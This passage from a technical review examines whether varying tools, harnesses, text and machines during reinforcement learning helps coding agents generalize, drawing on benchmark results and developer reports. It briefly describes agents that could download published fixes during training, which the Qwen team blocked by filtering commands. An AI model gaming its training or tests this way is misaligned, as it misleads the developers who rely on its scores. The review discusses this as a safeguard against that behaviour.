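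Windows and macOS machines are harder to supply in large numbers. Windows containers need Windows hosts, and Apple's licence restricts macOS to Apple hardware, with at most two macOS virtual machines on each Mac. The machine time may still be manageable. Du and colleagues' training run consisted of 64,776 attempts of about 15 minutes each. Running a tenth of them on 30 Macs with two virtual machines each would take about 27 hours, plus the time to reset the machines. Preparing the tasks is probably more work, because somebody has to find projects that build on macOS and check that their tests give consistent results there.

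### Where the analogy breaks

Many physical quantities vary smoothly. A robot that has practised with friction of 0.2 and 0.4 will probably manage at 0.3. Chen and colleagues' result for infinitely many environments assumes that a policy performs similarly in similar environments. Software often doesn't behave this way. Python 3.10 and 3.11 are consecutive versions, but only 3.11 includes `tomllib`. Practice with Bash and zsh doesn't teach PowerShell's syntax, which isn't close to either.

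However, a coding agent can often identify a software difference exactly. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand had to infer the cube's properties from how the cube moved, and even after ten seconds its memory gave little indication of the cube's mass. A coding agent can find the Python version in one step by running `python --version`. It can also read the project's instructions or look up an unfamiliar error, and it has usually learned something about PowerShell from text before its agent training.

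A coding agent may therefore succeed on a kind of machine it never saw in training, if training has taught it to inspect the machine and act on what it finds. Broad coverage would then matter less for coding agents than for robots. But the training environments would have to vary in ways that make inspection worthwhile, and an agent could still learn a fixed list of checks that covers only the facts its designers chose to vary.

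Designers of coding environments also have the advantage that containers run real software, whereas a robotics simulator only approximates friction. If they know which shell, Python versions and proxy settings users have, they can often reproduce that setup exactly instead of guessing a range.

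## Controlled experiments with randomized agent training

Putting PowerShell or a proxy into a training container may not teach an agent to cope with other machines. A good way to test this would be to train two copies of the same model, one in constant environments and one in varied ones, and compare them in conditions that are new to both. Few experiments with language-model agents come close to this. The closest ones vary tool descriptions or text, and related experiments vary screens, server contents or harnesses. All of these experiments train small models.

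### Perturbed tool calls

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 short tasks in five existing tests of tool use. Each task is single-turn, meaning the model reads a request and a list of tools, then has to make one correct call. For example, if the user asks for the capital of Brazil, the model should call `country_info.capital` with Brazil as the country. The benchmark applies 22 kinds of perturbation to these tasks, which gives 3,522 altered versions.

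| What changes | Kinds | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | A typo in the request | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters | 10–20 points |
| Stated cost or speed | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name and a higher price in its description | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | 6 | A timeout or a server error | About 30 points |

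The researchers trained only on the first 16 kinds and used run-time errors to test whether the benefits carried over.

ToolRL is a published reinforcement-learning recipe that uses about 4,000 clean examples. ToolRL-DR applies the same recipe to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, but replaces every clean example with a perturbed one. The experiment compares the resulting model with the one ToolRL's developers released. The table also includes the original Qwen model and a model trained on clean examples by supervised fine-tuning.

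| | Before this training | Clean examples, supervised | Clean examples, ToolRL | Perturbed examples, ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 60.8% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy with misleading cost or speed | 16.2% | 15.5% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy after a run-time error | 37.1% | 2.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The gap for each kind of perturbation is the accuracy on clean tasks minus the accuracy on perturbed ones. The share of it that randomization closed is

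(gap with ToolRL − gap with ToolRL-DR) / gap with ToolRL.

This is about 26% for misleading descriptions, (45.0 − 33.1)/45.0, and about 27% for run-time errors, (31.5 − 23.1)/31.5. Neither improvement is likely to be due to chance across the test tasks, but each model comes from a single training run. Accuracy on clean tasks showed no clear drop, though its margin of error is 6.5 points.

The original model had a run-time gap of 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR's. Ordinary training widened the gap to 31.5 points, so much of the benefit of randomization was in preventing that increase. Supervised training on clean examples was far more harmful, reducing accuracy after an error from 37.1% to 2.1%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can lose a useful behaviour when it never needs that behaviour in training.

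Out of 1,194 trials with an error, the ToolRL model stopped without making a second call in 380, and ToolRL-DR did so in about 240. Wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. Perturbed training therefore made the model more likely to try again but did not make its calls more accurate.

This benchmark gives full marks for correctly repeating a failed call, even when the error is for invalid or expired credentials. Outside the benchmark, repeating a call may never work, as with `npm install` on an offline machine. Recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when a timeout recurred on up to three calls.

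Another test measured how much training on some kinds of changes helps with others. Training only on changes to wording and available tools raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, so most of the gain came from practising the same kind of problem. Practice did not narrow the gap for duplicate and redundant tools, which was 14.3 points after clean training and 14.7 after perturbed training.

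### Irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in others. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, ALFWorld involves household chores, and SciWorld involves laboratory experiments. All four describe the situation to the model in text.

Reinforcement learning in one environment usually made the model worse in the others. The damage was smallest when the training environment had long descriptions and needed many steps.

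| Training environment | Characters per description | Average steps per attempt | Rank for performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld's household tasks. Sokoban kept that advantage when the researchers trained the model on it for twice as long, so the result didn't simply come from learning less. But neither length nor steps alone reproduces the ranking, and with only four environments, many other properties could explain it. Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative.

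They then tested the effect of description length directly by adding irrelevant text to about half the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the added text might describe a wall as blue or a monitor as showing a shopping page. The next table shows success rates averaged over the unseen environments. The first starting model had practised briefly on WebShop, and the second had learned from examples in every environment except Sokoban.

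| Starting model and training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| First, WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| First, Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Second, ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Second, WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Second, Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

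Added text improved results by 1 to 5 points in all six comparisons, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. They report relative gains of up to 42.5%, but their own success rates for the first starting model give gains of only 20% to 30%. The model's average stayed below its level before training in every case, so randomization mainly limited the loss, as it did with ToolRL-DR.

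A model also learns something different from training on irrelevant text than from training on varied machines. It learns to ignore the colour of the wall because the best action never depends on it. An agent on an unfamiliar laptop, however, has to notice that the shell is PowerShell and change its commands.

The supervised examples protected skills in the environments they covered, but made skill at Sokoban, which they left out, easier to lose. After WebShop training, the first model's Sokoban score stayed about the same (12.5% to 12.8%), while the second model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. If the same happens with shells, fine-tuning a model on Linux transcripts could make its knowledge of PowerShell easier to lose in later training.

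### Varied screens

Training on varied examples can also fail. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% lowered three models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points. They then fine-tuned one of these models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on web pages with different styles, zoom levels and text sizes.

None of the mixtures of 6,500 training examples helped on average, and training on about 25,000 did more harm. On zoomed pages with instructions that named the target, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% after the larger run. Accuracy fell most on the kinds of change the model had trained on.

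This counts against the simple view of domain randomization, that more variety always helps. But another 25,000 examples, from ordinary datasets, also made the model worse, so the training method may have been the problem. The method was supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here equal to only 0.042% of the model's parameter count. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same pages without the changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

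### Varied Linux containers

In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) varied something closer to a coding agent's machine. Their program hides short strings called flags in a Linux container, and the agent has to find them with shell commands. One technique stores the flag in a file's extended attributes, which `cat` doesn't show but `getfattr` does.

The program can make each container look like one of seven kinds of server, such as a web server or a mail server, with suitable users, host names, settings and logs. It hides eight flags in folders chosen from five locations. Some paths and accounts therefore vary, but the operating system, shell and installed versions don't, because every container starts from the same Ubuntu image with the same standard tools.

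The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 attempts and tested it on 15 hiding techniques kept out of training. They also used InterCode-CTF, an outside collection of 100 security puzzles.

| Model | Unseen hiding techniques | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 of 225 (11.6%) | 23 of 100 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62 of 225 (27.6%) | 32 of 100 |
| Supervised practice with the tool format, then reinforcement learning | 98 of 225 (43.6%) | 23 of 100 |

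The model clearly learned something about Unix that carried over to new techniques. The evidence that it carried over to other puzzles is weak, because the nine-task improvement could be chance, and the version that did best in the researchers' own containers didn't improve on the outside puzzles. Each version comes from one training run, and there is no comparison with a model trained to find the same flags in identical-looking servers, so the results don't show that varying the users, folders and settings caused the gains.

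The reward also affects how much an agent explores. Each flag adds 15 points and each turn subtracts one. A one-turn check therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the expected number of flags by more than 1/15, or about 0.07. LEGO-RL's reward does not depend on the number of steps.

### Varied harnesses on coding tasks

No published experiment appears to have varied a coding agent's operating system, paths, language versions or installed tools during training while holding everything else constant. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues wrote that Windows-specific training was still needed. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) addresses a related problem by varying the coding task, because agents trained only on bug reports don't reliably get better at other tasks, such as writing tests.

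The closest experiment on real bugs varies the harness, which the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a form of domain randomization. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5,543 attempts at 183 tasks in Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They used these attempts to train a version of Qwen3-8B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They excluded a fifth, minimal harness from training.

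One method of training the model compared each attempt only with others in the same harness, and a second compared attempts across all four harnesses. The first method raised the average score in the training harnesses by 0.48 points and the second by 0.77. In the unseen harness, the first lowered the score by 0.03 points and the second raised it by 0.13. All four score changes could be due to chance.

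The experiment provides little evidence about whether varied training transfers, because the models hardly improved. They solved only about 6% of the tasks, and their average scores ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The researchers also compared the new models with the starting model, not with one given the same amount of reinforcement learning in a single harness. Orchard's supervised training on two harnesses gave much clearer results.

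Comparing attempts across harnesses, like comparing them across machines, risks rewarding an attempt for its easier setting. Across three training runs of each method, however, comparing attempts between harnesses changed the score in the unseen harness by only 0.16 points on average (95% interval −0.41 to 0.72). Le and colleagues also found that the pooled rewards carried some information about which harness an attempt had used, so the risk may still matter for a model that learns more.

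To test directly whether training on varied machines teaches agents to adapt, researchers would need to train one agent in a container that never changes and another on varied machines, with the same tasks and number of attempts. Both agents would then work in that container and on an altered machine that neither had seen, giving four scores. If variety teaches agents to adapt, the second agent's advantage should be larger on the altered machine. An equal advantage in both places would suggest that it had only become better at programming.

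### Fitting the harness to the model

The opposite strategy is to make the model and its harness suit each other as closely as possible. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) does this with a method called HarnessAdapt-RL. It starts with Qwen3.5-9B and mini-swe-agent, and repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a group of bug-fixing tasks.
2. A second model studies the attempts and writes advice on how to approach each repair.
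3. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looks for recurring problems and proposes new tools or automatic reminders. The system keeps a proposal if it raises either the success rate or the share of attempts useful for training, and lowers neither.
4. The model trains on new attempts with the advice and the changed harness.

Early changes limited how much text the search tools returned and added editing tools that avoided errors with quotation marks. A later change ran the relevant tests automatically when the agent prepared its fix. The agent keeps the tools and reminders after training, but not the advice.

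| Training | Harness in the test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Plain | 47.8% | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| Advice, plain harness | Plain | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Advice, plain harness | Adapted | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | Plain | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | Adapted | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

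The full method beat standard training by 9.8, 12.6 and 6.4 points. These gains are much larger than any Le and colleagues got by varying harnesses, though the models and training methods differ. The model given standard training learned from twice as many attempts, but without help from the two stronger models. Each version comes from one training run.

Without its adapted tools and reminders, the specialized model scored 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower on the three benchmarks. It still did about as well in the plain harness as the model that had received advice and trained there throughout, scoring 0.7 points higher over all three benchmarks, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.3. Apart from the loss of the extra tools, then, specialization did not visibly hurt performance in the plain harness.

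Returning to the plain harness is an easy change, though. The adapted harness is mini-swe-agent with eight tools and five kinds of automatic feedback added, so the model could use Bash in both. A harness with a different call format would be a harder test. In Orchard's matrix, training in the wrong format lowered the score by about 32 points.

Specialization makes sense for a company that supplies both the model and the harness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which reinforcement learning runs in the same harness that customers use. But the company doesn't choose the customer's shell, Python version or proxy, so it could keep the harness constant and still vary the machine.

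The experiment also included a version of the model trained with hints that named the file and the change to make. It solved more tasks during training, but without the hints it scored 2.6 points lower overall than the model with standard training. The hints had let it skip finding the faulty code. Similarly, agents trained in a container with every package already installed may get too little practice at setup.

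During training with the standard method, the average number of test runs per attempt also fell, from 2.87 early in the first pass through the tasks to 1.58 early in the second. Attempts averaged 52 turns and the limit was 60, so extra tests could leave too few turns to finish. This fits the prediction that tight budgets discourage checking, although the model may also have come to need fewer tests.

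### From small models to long coding tasks

Only two of the experiments compare varied training with otherwise similar training that lacks the variation, and neither involves fixing code.

| Experiment | Parameters | Length of a task | Comparison without the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR | 3 billion | One call, or two after an error | Yes |
| Irrelevant text | 8 billion | 34 to 44 steps on average | Yes |
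| Varied screens | 7 billion | One click | No |
| Varied containers | 8 billion | Up to 18 turns | No |
| Varied harnesses | 8 billion | A whole bug fix | No |

A longer task gives an agent more chances to recover, so a gain on single calls can matter less. If retries succeeded independently at the rates for ToolRL and ToolRL-DR, the chance of recovering from an error would be 32% and 41% after one retry, and 98.0% and 99.5% after ten. But retries may not be independent, because an agent can keep repeating the same mistake, as the Cursor agent did with heredocs. On long tasks, the benefit of varied training probably depends on whether it teaches the agent to change its approach, and ToolRL-DR's results don't show whether it does.

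Larger models don't automatically avoid the problem. In two of the three model families that Zhou and colleagues tested at both sizes, the 32-billion-parameter version lost more accuracy after run-time errors than the 8-billion-parameter version. The newest models are much stronger than these. Claude Opus 5.5 lost only about 2 points between harnesses, so training on varied harnesses would have little left to improve. Unfamiliar machines may leave more room for improvement, since GPT-5.5 still failed to revise its strategy in more than a fifth of the runs in which Singh and colleagues had changed a fact about the machine.

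Useful checks are also harder to learn when tasks are long. In the group-based methods used here, every action in an attempt shares the same final reward, so a Python version check at step 1 gets credit only if the tests pass at the end. Suppose the check raises the success rate from 47% to 53%. Distinguishing that from chance takes roughly 550 attempts with the check and 550 without. LEGO-RL's training run had 64,776 attempts, so an agent should be able to learn a benefit of this size if wrong versions are common in training. If they occur in only 1% of attempts, the average benefit shrinks to a fraction of a percentage point, and even a run of that size might be too small for the agent to learn it.

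## Developers' accounts of varied training environments

Companies that develop coding agents train much larger models on far more attempts than small experiments do, so they could detect benefits that those experiments miss. Several have described in detail how they varied the harness, the tools or the environment during training, but most report only the finished model's scores. Of the developers discussed below, only Alibaba's Qwen team published a comparison that changed the amount of variety while keeping the amount of data the same.

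### KAT-Coder-V2.5

According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (July 2026), researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages to train their model KAT-Coder-V2.5. One agent wrote a script to install each project and run its tests, and another ran the script in a separate sandbox. The researchers accepted an environment only if the test runner found more than 90% of the expected tests and the results were reproducible.

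A prepared base environment, templates for each language and a library of earlier solutions raised the success rate of this process from 16.5% to 57.2%. The higher rate probably kept more of the awkward projects in the training set, but the shared templates may also have made the machines more alike.

The researchers describe three kinds of overfitting in a model trained with a single harness:

- **Action format.** The model keeps using the call format it practised, so a harness that expects another format can't read many of its calls.
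- **Context structure.** The model relies on the order in which the harness presents earlier messages, and does worse when that order changes.
- **Control flow.** The model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans poorly without that help.

In other experiments, Scale-SWE's malformed calls in two harnesses are likely examples of the first kind. Qwen3.8-27B's lower score in OpenCode, which doesn't prompt the model to continue after an overlong response, may be an example of the third.

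To reduce overfitting, Kuaishou ran reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and other harnesses. It also randomly rewrote tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts. Suppose `str_replace_editor` becomes `modify_file`, and its argument `old_str` becomes `before`. The success check still works because it doesn't depend on those names:

1. The harness turns the renamed call into the same change to the same file.
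2. After the agent finishes, the grader runs the tests that the bug had broken and the tests that already passed.
3. The grader reads the test runner's structured results and accepts the fix only if both sets pass.

The rest of the reward depends more on the harness. Kuaishou also penalizes invalid tool calls, which it detects by looking for an error marker in the output, so that check has to work in every harness.

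### Removing setup and adding faults

If the original code change also updated dependencies or settings, Kuaishou's researchers usually apply those updates before the agent starts, so that it works on code instead of setup. But they also introduce missing or mismatched dependencies, temporary command failures, truncated output and noisy logs, so that the agent learns to keep diagnosing problems.

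These choices are compatible because accidental faults can corrupt the reward, while deliberate ones are easier to control. In an early audit, about 16% of attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox. One group of bugs, including wrong environment variables, gave incorrect test results for 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. When adding deliberate faults, the builders can shorten the output the agent sees while giving the grader the full version. Leaving out a package takes more care because the final tests may need it too.

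The added faults can only partly replace setup practice, which involves a series of connected decisions. As with ToolRL-DR, temporary failures could also teach the model to retry when it should change its approach.

Kuaishou may also have directly rewarded KAT-Coder for checking its environment. The company's researchers noticed agents running tests without first validating the environment, and they used such failures to write criteria for a model that scores each attempt. If KAT-Coder now checks its environment more often, the cause could be that reward rather than the added faults.

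KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, the second-highest score among the five models compared, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. Kuaishou ran this comparison in Claude Code, one of the harnesses used to train KAT-Coder-V2.5, so the score doesn't show how well the model works in an unfamiliar harness. Kuaishou doesn't report results for a version trained without the harness changes or the added faults.

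### MiniMax M2 and M2.1

MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) is more candid about what went wrong. The company first expected that training M2 with more tools would teach it to use unfamiliar ones. Benchmark scores rose to a respectable level, but a different harness could make performance "plummet". MiniMax concluded that it had varied only the first of five things that can change during a task:

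- the available tools and their descriptions
- the system prompt, which contains the harness's standing instructions
- the user's request
- the environment, including files, codebases and online services
- the results that tools return

MiniMax then built training data meant to keep the model stable when any of these changed. It reports that M2 exceeded expectations in obscure harnesses, but gives no scores for M2 or the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

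MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026) does give scores for the next version. They are for SWE-bench Verified, in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and Droid, another coding agent.

| Model | Claude Code | Droid | mini-swe-agent | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 69.2% | 68.1% | 61.0% | 8.2 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 71.3% | 67.0% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.3% | 70.6% | 6.6 points |
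| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 13.1 points |

M2.1 improved by 3 to 6 points in every harness, but the gap between its best and worst scores hardly changed. A model that had only become better at programming in general would show the same pattern. For M2.1, MiniMax also built more than 100,000 environments in over ten languages, added tasks such as writing tests and reviewing code, and trained the model to handle different ways of shortening its context.

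Some of M2's trouble came from popular harnesses that discarded its earlier reasoning, which the model was designed to keep in the conversation. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), confirms that removing this reasoning lowered scores on agent benchmarks. A drop in a new harness can therefore come from lost reasoning rather than unfamiliar tool names.

That test is an ablation, a comparison in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system. The technical report also includes ablations of the model's attention mechanism, its division into specialized subnetworks, and a module that predicts several tokens ahead, but none compares training with and without varied harnesses. MiniMax kept the model's size and the amount of training data constant in the subnetwork test, but it describes no similar control in its account of varied training.

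Two other details of MiniMax's training affect how much an agent gains from checking its environment. The terminal tasks are based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and limited to ones suited to Linux and Docker. But MiniMax removed hints such as file paths from the instructions, so agents have more reason to look around. MiniMax also rewards faster completion, which could discourage checking. The reward depends on elapsed time rather than the number of steps, so a quick command such as `python --version` should reduce it only slightly.

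### Qwen, GLM and Laguna

The best controlled evidence from a developer is in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Harnesses use different templates to describe tools and format calls. For example, these two calls request the same file:

```
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "settings.py"}}
read_file(path="settings.py")
```

The researchers trained with different numbers of call-format templates, drawn from a collection of 21, while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. More templates meant less practice with each, so extra practice with any one template can't explain the gain. This is good evidence that varied call formats help, although it doesn't test unfamiliar machines.

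The researchers also found that training in one harness transferred poorly to others. Training on OpenHands transcripts helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent transcripts helped somewhat more in OpenHands. This agrees with Orchard's results. They trained the final model on transcripts from six harnesses, including these two.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on SWE-bench Verified varied little across SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands (70.6% to 71.3%), but all three harnesses had supplied training transcripts. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the model scored 64.3% in OpenHands and 56.2% in mini-swe-agent, so its consistency across harnesses also depended on the tasks.

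The Qwen team also tested MiniMax-M2.1, and the SWE-bench Verified results support MiniMax's claim that the model works well in several harnesses. M2.1 scored 74.8% in SWE-agent, 71.0% in OpenHands and 70.4% in mini-swe-agent. In a separate test of whether models follow the call formats of five harnesses, M2.1's accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 93.8%. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 100% with one format and 0% with another. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored at least 83.0% with every format, but its developer, the Qwen team, designed the test.

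The Qwen team also left the network on during reinforcement learning so that agents could install packages and read documentation. To stop agents from downloading published fixes, the team blocked commands that contained both a link to the project's repository and a word such as `git` or `curl`. The researchers inspected attempts by hand and concluded that the block worked.

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe GLM-4.7's successor in *GLM-5* (2026). They used RepoLaunch's method to build more than 10,000 environments in nine languages, added thousands of terminal tasks, and designed their training system to support different agent frameworks. When describing these environments, they do not compare them with a less varied set.

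GLM-5's supervised training also keeps mistakes in the context without training the model to reproduce them. Suppose a transcript contains a Bash command that fails in PowerShell, followed by the correct command. Training on both would teach the model to make the mistake, while deleting the failed command would remove the example of recovery. Keeping mistakes only as context might avoid some of the damage that supervised training on clean examples did in the ToolRL experiments.

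The Laguna models' developers ran reinforcement learning in a single harness but used transcripts from several in supervised training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of transcripts from OpenHands, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent and other outside harnesses, and attributes better generalization in internal evaluations to this variety.

| Model | What varied | Evidence given | Comparison without the variety |
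|---|---|---|---|
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Harnesses, tool formats, prompts, faults | Benchmark scores in Claude Code | None |
| MiniMax-M2 | Tools, prompts, requests, environments, results | Internal tests without scores | An earlier version, described without scores |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Languages, tasks, context handling | Scores in three harnesses | None; M2 differs in several ways |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Call templates, harnesses | Scores with different numbers of templates | Yes, for call templates |
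| GLM-5 | Projects, languages, terminal tasks, agent frameworks | Final benchmark scores | None described for the environments |
| Laguna | Harnesses in supervised training | Internal evaluations | No scores given |

### How much the accounts prove

When a developer adds data, repairs the sandbox and varies the harness in the same release, readers can't tell from a higher score which change helped. Kuaishou's sandbox repairs alone could have made a large difference. The same problem makes it hard to judge DeepSeek's explanation for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's stable scores across harnesses, and the effect of OpenAI's Windows training on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

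A smaller academic experiment isolates the effect of varied harnesses better. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five harness components: the system prompt, tools, tool output, context management and workflow. These versions can be combined into 243 harnesses, and the researchers trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different components appeared equally often. They compared the resulting models with models trained in a single harness on the same tasks, with a matched training budget.

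They then tested both in Claude Code, which neither had used in training. Varied training raised the average score across three benchmarks by 2.5 to 8.7 points, depending on model size and training algorithm. This supports Kuaishou's use of varied harnesses, but the tasks were general office and computer work, and the models had 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

Varied training doesn't necessarily make a model behave the same way in every harness. Le and colleagues measured how often their model took different kinds of action, such as reading or editing a file. Switching harnesses changed this mix far more than reinforcement learning across all four harnesses did. Some of that variation is appropriate, because the harnesses offer different tools.

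The agreement among developers is still some evidence that varying the harness helps. Doing so complicates training, so companies have a reason to stop if their internal tests show no benefit. MiniMax also admitted that its first approach had failed, which makes its account more credible than one that only promoted the final model. But the developers aren't fully independent, because they read one another's reports, and the Qwen team's templates include formats from DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax models. Companies also have little reason to publish methods that didn't help.

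The developers' agreement is therefore stronger evidence that narrow training causes trouble in other harnesses than it is for any particular fix. They also agree mostly about harnesses. Kuaishou added faults and MiniMax varied files and online services, but the terminal tasks that MiniMax and the GLM team describe used Docker containers. Of these developers, only OpenAI describes training a coding model for Windows.
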